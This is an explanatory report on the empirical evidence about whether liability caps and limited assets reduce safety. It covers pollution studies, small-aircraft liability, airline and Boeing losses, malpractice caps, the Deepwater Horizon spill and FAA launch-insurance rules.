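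This kind of evidence is hard to interpret mainly because small companies enter an industry for many reasons, such as new technology or lower costs. An increase in their number after a change in liability is not enough to establish that they entered because of the change, or that they were less careful than the companies they replaced.

In one extreme case, Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone in 1973 to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River in Virginia, and Kepone dust covered the floor of the Life Sciences plant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company never paid because by then it was worth $32.

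Alberini and Austin compared toxic spills and releases from 1987 to 1995 across states with different laws on the cleanup of hazardous waste. Twenty-seven states imposed strict liability on polluters in 1987, and 40 did by 1995. The other states relied on negligence.

States with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. A simple comparison therefore made the rule look harmful, since states that had it also had more spills. When the model included the states' choice of rule, strict liability appeared to make spills less serious. The published version, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin 2002), reports that strict liability reduced both the frequency and the severity of releases. These results depend heavily on whether the model captures why states chose their liability rules.

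The effect also varied with company size. In states with strict liability, a greater presence of small companies was associated with more releases, which suggests that small companies there may have specialized in riskier work. Liability may have changed which companies did this work without necessarily increasing the number of small companies.

### Parent companies and toxic waste

All the changes so far increased what companies had to pay, but in 1998 the US Supreme Court reduced liability for some corporate groups. Under the federal Superfund law, which governs the cleanup of toxic sites, courts in some parts of the country had held a parent company liable for its subsidiary's pollution if the parent controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to do so. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Court ruled that a parent would normally have to pay only if it had run the polluting plant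 itself or had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment. About half the plants in their data were in regions where parents had faced the broader liability, so the ruling gave those parents new protection. The other plants were in regions where courts already applied a narrow rule, so it changed little there. The researchers used EPA data from 1994 to 2003 on nearly 7,000 parent companies, averaging 2.8 plants each. They could compare plants with the same parent, and plants using the same chemicals, across the two groups of regions.

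In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic pollution of the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the others. Akey and Appel found no significant change in production or employment, so higher output did not explain the increase. Changes to equipment and production processes that reduce pollution fell by 15% to 17%, but improvements in operating practices, such as record keeping, did not fall. The increase in pollution was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, where the parent's liability had mattered most.

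This is some of the strongest evidence that companies spend less on prevention when they expect to pay less for harm. A court made the change, similar plants elsewhere were not affected, and the data cover precautions as well as pollution. Investors also seem to have understood the stakes, since shares of the parent companies with the most to gain rose by about 1% around the time the Court heard the case.

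The study relies on plants to report their own emissions, although the EPA audits them and can penalize false reports. The ruling may also have made the EPA less willing to pursue subsidiaries close to insolvency, in which case weaker enforcement caused part of the effect. And landfill waste is routine pollution that managers can measure every year, unlike an accident they have never seen.

### Caps, limited assets and rare disasters

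The table sorts the main studies by what limited the companies' payments and what the researchers measured.

| Study | What limited the payment | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Boomhower | The operator's assets and bond | Exits, output, orphan wells, rule violations and blowouts |
| Akey and Appel | The subsidiary's assets, once the parent was protected | Toxic waste released to the ground, and precautions against it |
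| Alberini and Austin | The polluter's assets | Toxic spills and releases |
| Brooks | The assets of the carrier an oil company might hire | How often oil companies contracted out |
| Homan and Steiner | A statutory cap with broad exceptions | Tanker and barge spills above 1,000 or 10,000 gallons |
| Maniloff | A statutory cap with broad exceptions | Producers' expected profits |

Only the studies of the Oil Pollution Act deal with a statutory cap, and none of them isolates the cap's effect on safety. This gap matters little in the basic economic model, where a cap works much like a lack of assets, but the two may differ a good deal in practice. Akey and Appel found that pollution rose mainly at plants whose parent companies were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Those parents may have cut precautions partly because they were short of cash. A rich company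 with a statutory cap is not short of cash and has a valuable business to protect, so a limit of the same size might reduce its safety spending by less.

Statistical studies of rare disasters also have too few events to detect moderate changes in risk, and better methods cannot solve this problem. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year. Together they would have about ten disasters in a decade. If a new law reduced the risk by 23%, the same amount that violations fell in Texas, they would have about eight in the next decade. Chance alone often moves such a count by three in either direction, so researchers could not distinguish the drop from luck. Akey and Appel could detect a change of 5% to 9% because thousands of plants report their pollution every year.

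The results for routine pollution apply to disasters to the extent that the same precautions prevent both. A driller that trains its crew and maintains its equipment may prevent small leaks as well as blowouts. Violations and blowouts both fell in Texas, which is consistent with this. But if preventing a disaster requires separate safeguards, such as a backup system that nobody uses in an ordinary year, a company could reduce small leaks and still neglect those safeguards.

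## Statistical studies of liability limits in aviation and medicine

When the law changes a manufacturer's liability, both the manufacturer and its customers may change how careful they are, and the two effects are hard to separate. American law on small aircraft makes this easier. Under the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, accident victims normally can no longer sue the manufacturer once an aircraft is 18 years old. By then the manufacturer can do little to make the aircraft safer, but the owner and pilot still can.

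### What happened when small aircraft turned 18

In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok found that aircraft accidents became less likely once the manufacturer was no longer liable. Tabarrok put the drop in probability at about 13.6% in a 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*. He and Helland argue that the right to sue had worked like insurance for owners and pilots, who took more care when it ended because they had more to lose from an accident.

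In an earlier version of *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) sampled 20,000 aircraft from the federal registry and traced their accidents from 1982 to 2003. They tested whether the gap in accidents between aircraft over and under 18 years old changed after 1994, allowing for model, year of manufacture, calendar year and the gradual effects of age. Simply comparing older aircraft with newer ones would mislead, because the two differ in design and use.

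In that version, the end of liability reduced the chance of an accident by 11%, from a base of 0.74% a year. A second test used only data from after the law passed, when aircraft were turning 18 in different years, and produced almost the same estimate. When the researchers pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no reduction. A comparison of only 17- and 19-year-old aircraft suggested a 16% reduction, but that could be due to chance.

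Owners and pilots changed how they used the affected aircraft after the law passed. In a federal survey, the share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5%. The share of hours flown at night, when accidents are almost twice as likely to be fatal, fell by two-thirds. The size of these changes is uncertain because the survey reported results for whole models and covered only two years after the law passed. Total flying hours may also have fallen, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

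Precautions were harder to measure because the records cover only flights that ended in an accident, and careful pilots have fewer accidents. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, which should affect careful and careless pilots more equally. In this group, the end of liability raised the share of aircraft inspected in the past year by 14 percentage points, the share of pilots who filed a flight plan by 13 points, and seat belt use by 5 points. Seat belts reduce injuries in a crash, and a flight plan helps rescuers notice a missing aircraft, so pilots were limiting the severity of accidents as well as trying to prevent them.

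The two versions of the study differ on serious accidents. Tabarrok's post reports that both minor and major accidents without mechanical failure declined. In the working paper, only minor accidents fell, and the estimates implied that they had almost disappeared, which the researchers thought implausible. They also calculated that the law would have prevented about 58 deaths in a year like 1993. That figure assumes that fatal accidents fell in proportion to the rest, which the working paper's breakdown does not support. Pilots already had a strong reason to avoid fatal crashes, whether or not their families could sue.

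This evidence does not show whether manufacturers spend less on safety when they expect to pay less in damages. The aircraft had left the factory at least 18 years before the manufacturers' liability ended, so Helland and Tabarrok could attribute the change to owners and pilots. A test of manufacturers would have to follow aircraft designed after 1994, the first of which turned 18 long after the study's data end.

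Even that test might find little effect. At 5% interest, a dollar of damages in 18 years has a present value of about 42 cents, so a company choosing a design today already gives less weight to lawsuits that far away. The Act also removes the financial reason for preventing defects only if they appear late in an aircraft's life, as metal fatigue does.

The result also depends on who bears the loss when the company stops paying. Pilots and owners control how an aircraft is flown and maintained, so they could respond by taking more care. People who live on a coast could do little to prevent a tanker spill, even if a cap on the owner's liability left them bearing more of the loss.

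### Liability costs and an older fleet

Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, studied an earlier period, when manufacturers' liability was growing. Liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and Nelson and Drews conclude that this reduced sales of new aircraft by 90%. They estimate that the accident rate was 25% to 35% higher between 1981 and 2000 because owners kept flying old planes and the fleet aged. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which have higher accident and fatality rates.

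The accident rate fell by 30% between 1981 and 1994, according to figures that Rodriguez (2005) cites in *Tort Reform & GARA*. Nelson and Drews's estimate means that it would have fallen further if owners had kept replacing their aircraft.

The estimate also depends on how much of the collapse in sales resulted from liability. Manufacturers had no doubt that liability was the cause. Cessna's chief executive called lawsuits the only reason the company stopped making single-engine planes in 1986. Over the next eight years, Cessna spent almost $25 million a year defending suits, including at least one over a 47-year-old airplane.

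However, the timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) notes that shipments dropped sharply from 1980, several years before insurance costs soared. Fuel had become expensive, the economy was in recession, and the boom of the late 1970s had left plenty of cheap used aircraft. Shipments of recreational vehicles, which are also expensive and use a lot of fuel, fell by 75% between 1978 and 1980. Congress later ended tax breaks that had favored new aircraft. If liability caused only part of the fall in aircraft sales, it also caused only part of the fleet's aging and the extra accidents.

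The effect of an aircraft's age on accident risk is uncertain too. People who fly old aircraft may have less money for maintenance or less experience than those who buy new ones. In Helland and Tabarrok's overall figures, aircraft over 18 years old were less likely than younger ones to have an accident in a given year, perhaps because their owners flew them less. Estimates of how much age adds to the risk therefore depend heavily on how well researchers adjust for hours flown and differences between pilots.

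Still, liability can plausibly make an industry less safe by keeping old products in use, especially when lawsuits are poor at identifying careless companies. Rodriguez describes a review by Beech, another manufacturer, of 203 crashes over four years. Federal investigators had attributed none of them to a design or manufacturing defect, but Beech spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. If a company pays much the same however well it builds its aircraft, liability raises its prices without giving it a reason to build better ones. This is an argument for more accurate lawsuits, but it does not imply that a company would take more care if the law capped what it owed for harm it did cause.

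### Airlines and limits on passengers' claims

No study appears to isolate the effect of the Warsaw or Montreal limits on airline safety. Such a study would be difficult because the treaties cover international journeys, while an airline may use the same mechanics, crews and aircraft on domestic routes. An airline cannot easily maintain an aircraft to a lower standard for only some of its passengers. Governments also raised the limits in stages, over decades when aircraft and regulation were improving anyway.

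Airlines have other reasons to avoid crashes. A regulator can ground an unsafe airline, as the FAA did to six of the 98 US airlines that Funari (2011) studied in *Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry*. A crash can also destroy an aircraft and drive away passengers. Insurance covers most of the direct costs, including passengers' claims, but not lost business. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that crashes were followed by little or no loss of demand before the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978, and by only weak signs of a loss in the following years.

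In *The role of aviation laws and legal liability in aviation disasters*, Walker, Walker and colleagues (2014) studied the share prices of US airlines and aircraft manufacturers after accidents. Prices fell most when state law applied and set no limit on damages, and less when a treaty or federal law restricted what families could claim. This suggests that a limit reduces the penalty shareholders expect, but it doesn't show whether airlines respond by spending less on safety.

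Airlines' share prices fall only slightly after fatal crashes. Funari describes three studies. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that the airline lost 0.94% of its market value on average, and a later study put the loss at 1.2%. Mitchell and Maloney found a loss of 1.6% when the airline was at fault and none when it was not. They attributed 42% of the loss to higher insurance costs. For an airline worth $10 billion, a 1.6% fall is $160 million. If the crash killed 200 people and we value each life at $10 million, the harm is $2 billion, more than 12 times as much.

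Mitchell and Maloney's result is encouraging in one respect, because it suggests that investors punish carelessness rather than bad luck. But in *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein attribute the movements in airline share prices to short-term trading and conclude that the market gives airlines no direct reason to improve safety.

An airline's finances may affect its safety more than liability limits do. In studies cited by Funari, Rose measured financial health by operating profits, Dionne and colleagues by debt, and Noronha and Singal by bond ratings. All three studies found more accidents at financially weaker airlines. The economic models predict this, because an airline close to bankruptcy has less to lose. But such an airline may also lack the cash for maintenance and training, in which case raising its liability would not help.

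Funari also tested whether lawsuits make airlines safer, using data from 1990 to 2006. When an airline faced ten more federal lawsuits in one quarter, it had about one fewer injury in the next. The number of accidents and less serious incidents did not fall. FAA fines, which averaged about $25,000, did not measurably improve safety.

The evidence that lawsuits improve safety is weaker than it looks. Families file many suits after a crash with many injuries, and the following quarter will usually have fewer injuries even if the airline changes nothing. Funari adjusted for each airline's average record, but that average includes the crash, so the quarters after it can look unusually safe. Lawsuits could therefore appear to reduce injuries without any deterrent effect.

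### What the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing

Damages to victims can be a small part of what a disaster costs a company, as Boeing's losses after two 737 MAX crashes show. The crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people, and regulators then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Claims Journal (2021) reported that the crashes had cost Boeing about $20 billion by November 2021. Much of this came from the grounding. In July 2019, Boeing took a $5.6 billion charge to cover airlines' costs, according to Fortune (2020).

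Boeing agreed to pay much less to the victims' families in its two settlements with the Justice Department. These created funds totaling $944.5 million, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, or about $2.7 million for each person killed. Families also settled separately with Boeing. If those settlements averaged $10 million per victim, the families' total, including the funds, would be about $4.4 billion.

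The criminal penalties were smaller still. Boeing agreed to pay $243.6 million in 2021 (Fortune, 2021) and another $243.6 million in 2025, after a credit for the first payment (Air Data News). A judge dismissed the criminal case in November 2025.

If the law had capped the families' damages at $1 billion, Boeing would have saved about $3.4 billion in this example but still faced most of its other losses. The prospect of losing $20 billion did not prevent the crashes. Boeing's managers may have greatly underestimated the risk of a crash, and larger potential losses do little to correct that mistake.

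Boeing lost so much because its customers could not use the product that had failed. A company that harms strangers while its product keeps working for customers might lose much less business, so a liability cap would remove more of its incentive to take care.

### Caps on malpractice damages

The closest test of a dollar cap on liability comes from medicine. Since the 1970s, many US states have capped the damages patients can win in malpractice suits. They did so at different times, so researchers can compare changes in care between states that adopted a cap and states that did not. California's 1975 law limited damages for pain and suffering to $250,000. Like most malpractice caps, it did not limit compensation for lost earnings or medical bills. A patient awarded $1 million for those losses and $2 million for pain and suffering would collect $1.25 million.

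Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly patients with serious heart disease. In states that adopted caps or other direct limits on liability, spending on these patients' care fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. Doctors had probably been ordering some tests and treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Helland and Tabarrok cite this as evidence that liability substantially increases such "defensive medicine". A cap can therefore save money by discouraging precautions that were not worth taking.

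Other researchers have found that caps make care worse. Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, used US birth records from 1989 to 2001 and found that caps on damages for pain and suffering increased complications of labor and cesarean sections. A different reform, which stopped patients from collecting one defendant's share of damages from another, reduced both. That reform can leave doctors paying for more of their own mistakes.

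*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) examined five states that adopted damage caps between 2003 and 2005. It tracked complications that good hospital care can often prevent, such as infections after surgery. Patient safety in these states gradually worsened compared with states that did not adopt caps. If hospitals relax their precautions slowly, a study that ends a year or two after the law changes may miss the effect.

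In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found no evidence that caps made treatment worse, but they did find signs that care improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher standard. This fits the economic models, in which a clear negligence standard can keep people careful even when their liability is limited. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between liability and the quality of care.

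These findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. An elderly heart patient's survival depends largely on the disease, so a modest decline in care might not change the death rate. Preventable complications are more sensitive to the quality of care. On balance, the evidence suggests that malpractice caps have a small effect on safety, but whether that effect is harmful remains unclear.

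Insurance may explain why the effect is small. A doctor's insurer normally pays the damages, and premiums usually depend more on the doctor's specialty and location than on past claims. A cap therefore reduces a cost that the doctor hardly bore. A company that pays for accidents out of its own funds could react much more strongly to a cap.

Malpractice caps also differ from a cap on the total damages for a disaster because they apply to each patient or claim. A hospital that injures 100 patients may have to pay up to the cap 100 times, so it still gains by preventing the next injury. An oil company that has reached a cap on its total damages owes no further damages if the spill spreads to another hundred miles of coast.

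Hospitals also get far more practice at preventing errors. A large hospital treats thousands of patients a year, so its managers can see infection rates rise and correct the cause, regardless of liability law. Doctors meet the people they might harm and can lose their licenses for poor care. A company whose worst accidents are very rare may get no warning comparable to rising infection rates after it cuts back on safety.

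## Case records from the Deepwater Horizon spill and commercial space launch

Disasters too rare for statistics can still leave detailed records. After a major accident, investigators question the crew, courts publish internal emails and companies report what they paid. Researchers can use these records to learn why people made a decision, in what order things went wrong and who bore the cost. How often a liability limit leads to a disaster remains unknown from these records, because nobody investigates the thousands of wells and launches completed safely under the same limit.

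### What BP and its partners paid

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well, about 50 miles off the coast of Louisiana. The resulting explosion and fire killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and the well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP operated the well and owned 65% of it. Anadarko owned 25%, and MOEX, a subsidiary of a Japanese company, owned 10%. Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton pumped the cement that should have sealed the well.

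At the time of the Deepwater Horizon spill, federal law capped liability for damages from an offshore well at $75 million but did not cap liability for cleanup costs. In 2018 BP put its total cost from the spill at about $65 billion before tax. The table lists its main payments.

| What BP paid for | Amount | Did the cap apply to this kind of cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup and emergency response | More than $14 billion | No |
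| Claims by people and businesses, through a compensation fund that ran until early 2012 | About $6.2 billion | Yes |
| A court settlement with people and businesses in 2012 | At least $7.8 billion | Mostly |
| Damage to natural resources | $8.1 billion | Yes |
| Economic losses of five states and their local governments | Up to $5.9 billion | Yes |
| Civil penalty under the Clean Water Act | $5.5 billion | No |
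| Criminal settlement | $4 billion | No |

BP's partners and contractors paid much less than BP. Anadarko paid BP $4 billion and MOEX paid it about $1.1 billion to settle BP's claims against them, which reduced BP's own loss. Transocean paid $1.4 billion in civil and criminal penalties. Halliburton agreed to pay about $1.1 billion, mostly to private claimants.

The damages in the table total about $28 billion, more than 370 times the cap. Costs to which the cap did not apply total about $23.5 billion. If the cap had held, BP would have saved more than half of the combined total, but the spill would still have been one of the most expensive industrial accidents in history.

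### Why the cap did not hold

BP voluntarily gave up its liability cap. *Drill Baby . . . Spill Baby* (Jones 2010) reports that BP quickly promised to pay all "legitimate" claims and, under pressure from President Obama, set up a $20 billion fund for them. A commentary in Resources, published by the think tank Resources for the Future, suggests that BP may have waived the cap because it expected to lose it in court. The cap would not have applied if the spill resulted from gross negligence or a breach of a federal safety regulation, and in 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent.

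The government could also make BP pay in ways that did not depend on the cap. The Clean Water Act fines polluters for each barrel they spill. In *Deepwater Drilling*, Cohen, Gottlieb and colleagues (2011) calculated that a spill of five million barrels could lead to fines of $5.5 billion to $21.5 billion, or 73 to 285 times the cap. The government can use the threat of such penalties to obtain a broader settlement, as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

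State law offered less help than Cohen and colleagues expected. They noted that Louisiana was the only one of the five Gulf states to cap damages, so victims in the other four could sue in state court. But in 2011 the judge handling the main federal case ruled that maritime law displaced state-law claims. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the federal cap was "not generally binding" but probably still reduced what a company could expect to pay.

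The outcome also depended on BP's wealth. The most an offshore operator had to show was $150 million in assets or insurance, according to another article in Resources. If a company that barely met this requirement had drilled the well, losing the cap would have made little difference, because the company would have gone bankrupt and left the public with nearly all the bill.

### Did the cap encourage BP to take risks?

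In June 2010, while the well was still leaking, the economist Michael Greenstone told a House committee that the liability cap gave oil companies an incentive to cut corners. A company deciding where to drill and what safety equipment to buy compares the cost with the damages it expects to pay. Greenstone argued in *Liability and Financial Responsibility for Oil Spills Under the Oil Pollution Act* (2010) that a cap distorts this comparison most near coasts and in sensitive waters, where a spill would do the most harm. He also said nobody could know whether the outcome would have been different without the cap.

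Jones, a lawyer for an association of water agencies, went further and called it "inconceivable" that the cap had played no part in BP's thinking. The $75 million cap was tiny for BP, which took in that much in less than three hours on 2009 sales of $239 billion. But Jones cites no document in which anyone at BP mentioned the cap. The article also concedes that BP's managers may never have imagined a leak they couldn't stop, in which case they would not have thought about who would pay for one.

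Another weakness in the argument is that dangerous shortcuts, which Jones and members of Congress accused BP of taking, can cause a company to lose the cap. A manager who knew the law well enough to rely on the cap would also have known that a single breach of a safety regulation could remove it. The cap gave more protection to a company that chose a risky location and then followed every rule, which is closer to Greenstone's example of where to drill.

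Critics of Greenstone and Jones usually reply that oil companies expect to pay for a big spill whatever the cap, so raising it would change little. The commentary in Resources accepts part of this but warns that the next company to have a spill may not waive its cap. The other article in Resources adds that the industry would not fight to keep caps if they were worthless. That is a fair point, though a cap could be worth a lot to an oil company's shareholders without changing how the company runs its rigs.

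### The decisions at the well

In January 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, appointed by President Obama, blamed the blowout on several "separate risk factors, oversights, and outright mistakes" (quoted in Cohen and colleagues). By April 20, 2010, the day of the blowout, the well was nearly six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget, and each extra day cost about $1 million.

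Several of the decisions that the commission criticized saved time. BP used six centralizers, devices that hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can fill the space around it evenly, although Halliburton's modeling called for 21. BP also sent home a crew that could have tested the finished cement, and planned to replace the heavy drilling mud in the upper part of the well with seawater before setting a final cement plug, which left less weight holding down the oil and gas. On the last evening, BP and Transocean staff misread a pressure test that indicated the well was not sealed.

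The commission found that many of these choices saved the companies time and money, whether or not anyone intended it. It found no sign that BP had formally analyzed how the risks added up. Jones notes that federal inspectors had visited the rig three times in the previous year, including once in March 2010, and identified no safety concerns.

In an internal email about the decision not to use more centralizers, a BP engineer agreed with a manager's view of the "risk/reward equation". He was concerned that the extra devices might jam the pipe on its way down, and he preferred to risk a poor cement job, which BP could repair later. Both were ordinary drilling problems that would take BP time and money to fix, and neither was an oil spill. If people on the project thought about the cement this way, the size of the liability cap could hardly have affected their decision.

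A rough calculation using the payments in the table supports the same conclusion. With the cap in force, a blowout would have cost BP about $23.5 billion, so spending $1 million on another day of work would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a blowout by at least 1 in 24,000. Without the cap, the cost would have been about $51.5 billion, and a reduction of 1 in 52,000 would have been enough. Testing the cement would probably have met either threshold easily. BP's managers did not know in advance what a blowout would cost, but they would have had to underestimate the cost or the risk enormously for the cap to change their decision.

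This evidence is strongest for the last few weeks of drilling. A cap could have more influence years earlier, when executives decide how much to spend on training, how to pay managers or whether to drill in deep water. The investigation of a single well provides little evidence about those earlier decisions. According to the commentary in Resources, a bigger potential loss gives executives more reason to correct people in their company who misjudge risks.

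### Containing a blowout in deep water

Economic models predict that a company with capped liability will neglect measures that make accidents less severe, even if it does a reasonable job of preventing them. The oil industry's preparations for a deep-water blowout closely fit this prediction.

The commission found that when the well blew out, BP had no tested way to stop the flow quickly at that depth. The only proven method was to drill a second well to intercept the first, which takes months. In early May BP lowered a steel dome over the main leak, but icy crystals of gas and water clogged it. In late May it tried to force the oil back down with heavy mud, which also failed. Engineers closed the well on July 15 with a stack of valves they had put together during the spill.

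BP's level of preparation was typical of major oil companies. At a House hearing in June 2010, members of Congress pointed out that other companies had response plans very similar to BP's. Some of the plans listed walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico, among the animals to protect there. ExxonMobil's chief executive acknowledged that the industry was poorly equipped to handle a spill of this kind. In July, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion to build a shared containment system, which they could have built years earlier for far less than the spill cost.

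However, the cap does not explain the neglect very well. In the models, a company ignores severity because it pays the same amount however bad the accident becomes, but BP's bill grew with every day of the leak. The court later found that about 3.2 million barrels had reached the Gulf, or roughly 37,000 a day. At the lower rate that Cohen and colleagues used, $1,100 a barrel, each day added about $40 million in possible fines. At the higher rate for gross negligence, each day added almost $160 million. The cap did not apply to these fines or to cleanup costs, which also rose.

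A better explanation may be that containment equipment costs too much for one company but little when split across an industry. Suppose a system costs $1 billion, or $50 million a year at 5% interest, and would save its owner $30 billion in a blowout. A company with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a blowout expects to save $30 million a year, so it would not buy the system alone. If four such companies shared the cost, each would pay $12.5 million a year for the same expected saving. But each may wait for the others to organize it, especially if none of them believes a blowout will happen.

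The federal government had not required companies to have deep-water containment equipment before the spill. By the end of 2010, it was telling them to show that they could contain a blowout before it would let them drill. The companies' investment that year therefore cannot show how they would have responded to a higher liability limit alone.

### How the FAA decides how much insurance a launch needs

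Commercial space launch has had hundreds of flights and no disaster among the public, so its liability rules have never been tested the way the Macondo blowout tested the cap on oil spill liability.

A launch company must insure itself up to the maximum probable loss, and the government's indemnity applies above that. Under eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, the FAA sets this amount by counting only third-party losses with a probability of at least 1 in 10 million and government property losses with a probability of at least 1 in 100,000. Less likely losses don't affect the amount, however severe they would be.

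The FAA (2021) described its method in a report to Congress. A computer simulates thousands of ways the rocket could fail and estimates where the pieces would land and how many people they would kill or seriously injure. The FAA uses the results to calculate the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. It finds the number of casualties at which this chance falls to 1 in 10 million, counts each casualty as $3 million, and allows for property damage.

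Suppose the simulations for a launch give these results:

| Number of casualties | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| 30 | 1 in 10 million |
| 500 | 1 in 100 million |

The company would need insurance for 30 casualties, or $90 million, plus an allowance for property. The accident with 500 casualties would not count, so moving the flight path away from a town to eliminate that accident would not change its insurance requirement. Under this calculation, companies can lower their requirement by reducing the harm from moderately unlikely accidents, but not from the very worst ones.

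Officials proposed the threshold of 1 in 10 million in 1996 because they believed Congress wanted companies to buy some insurance; they did not derive it from insurance data. They thought a launch from a federal site had no more than about a 1 in 1 million chance of injuring anyone in the public, so a threshold at that level would have produced a maximum probable loss of zero. An industry committee recounts this history in the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024) and recommends raising the threshold to 1 in 1 million. In the example above, that would cut the required insurance from $90 million to $30 million and leave the government responsible for the difference.

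### What government auditors criticized

Until the mid-2010s, the FAA used a much simpler method based on a single accident. Analysts estimated how many people the debris would hit, then added 50% for casualties from fires and collapsing buildings near the launch site. They multiplied the total by $3 million and added another 50% for property damage. If debris hit 20 people, for example, the FAA would count 30 casualties and require $135 million of insurance.

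GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012) questioned almost every part of this method. The FAA had not changed the $3 million figure since 1988, and insurers and risk modelers thought it was too low. Modelers usually estimate building damage first and use it to estimate casualties, whereas the FAA did the reverse. Insurers also simulated tens of thousands of possible disasters, while the FAA relied on one. FAA officials replied that their method was cautious and that their own checks supported it, but GAO could not review those checks because the FAA had not written them down.

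The FAA then adopted the simulations. The FAA dates the change to April 2015, and the GAO dates it to April 2016. According to GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017), contractors found that the old method had probably overestimated casualties, and the revisions tended to reduce how much insurance launch companies had to buy.

The $3 million figure has been harder to change. An FAA-funded study suggested roughly doubling it. The industry committee wanted to keep it, because casualties determine most of the maximum probable loss and a higher figure would raise insurance costs almost in proportion. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) also asked the FAA to reconsider its probability thresholds. GAO still lists that recommendation and two others from the report as open. It closed a fourth in May 2026, after the FAA chose a preferred simulation tool for all launches.

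### Claims and falling debris

By 2012, insurers had paid no third-party claims for an American commercial launch, according to the GAO. They had paid some for government launches, including one over a 2006 Air Force failure that caused about $30 million in property damage. Cackley (2014) told Congress in *Commercial Space Launches* that no claim worldwide had been large enough to reach a government's layer of coverage. American companies then had to carry an average of $82 million in insurance per launch.

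The industry has since grown quickly. Tolliver, Fowler and Merrifield, in *U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems*, count 730 FAA-licensed launches between January 1989 and September 2024, including 117 in 2023. The industry committee reported in 2024 that no launch had injured an uninvolved member of the public and that third-party claims had been a small fraction of the required insurance.

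Recent failures of SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, have brought debris closer to people. In January 2025 a Starship broke up over the Caribbean. Via Satellite (2025) reported that the FAA slowed or held aircraft near the falling debris, and that some pilots asked to divert because they were running low on fuel. Wattles and Fatahi, in *Regulators are investigating reports of property damage from SpaceX Starship's explosion*, described reports of damage in the Turks and Caicos Islands. The FAA later confirmed minor damage to one vehicle and no injuries.

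Britain, which is responsible for the islands, raised its concerns with the American government. ProPublica reported that the FAA nonetheless approved another Starship flight a few months later, on condition that it first complete the investigation of the most recent explosion. *Mexico challenges SpaceX airspace use as debris hits coast* (YAC News, November 2026) reported that Starship debris had reached a turtle-nesting beach in Mexico and that the Mexican government might try to have the launch site moved.

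None of these incidents is known to have produced a claim close to the insurance limit, but the public record has gaps. Vogell and Philip (2026), in *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*, found that SpaceX used tourists' videos to help track debris from one of the 2025 explosions. The FAA refused to release information about where debris had fallen.

The number of launches could rise much further. Regulators are reviewing a SpaceX plan for 456 Starship launches a year from Texas (Grush, 2026, *SpaceX Plan to Launch 456 Starships a Year in Texas Under Review*). If each launch had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing losses above its insurance, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 1 in 22,000 a year. Under the industry committee's proposed threshold, that chance could be ten times higher.

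### Has the indemnity made launch companies less careful?

In its 2012 review, the GAO examined what the indemnity might cost the government and how it affected competition with foreign companies. It did not examine whether launch companies spent less on safety because of the indemnity, and the claims record cannot show whether they did.

If the FAA's estimates are right, the government's indemnity is worth too little to affect safety spending. A fully insured launch has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of causing losses that exceed its insurance, and the government covers up to about $3.1 billion of that excess. The government's expected payment is therefore no more than $310 per launch. By comparison, insurers charged companies about 1% of the amount covered, or roughly $1 million for $100 million of insurance.

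If the FAA has badly underestimated the risk, the indemnity could be worth a lot. If each launch had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss that used up the whole layer, the indemnity would be worth $3.1 million per launch. Even at that risk, there would be a 48% chance of no such loss in 730 launches, so the clean record cannot rule out a risk 10,000 times higher than the FAA's threshold.

Regulation also hides any effect of the indemnity. A company cannot launch without an FAA license, which requires that the risk to each member of the public be no more than 1 in 1 million. If this rule requires more precautions than a company would choose on its own, the company will take the same precautions with or without an indemnity.

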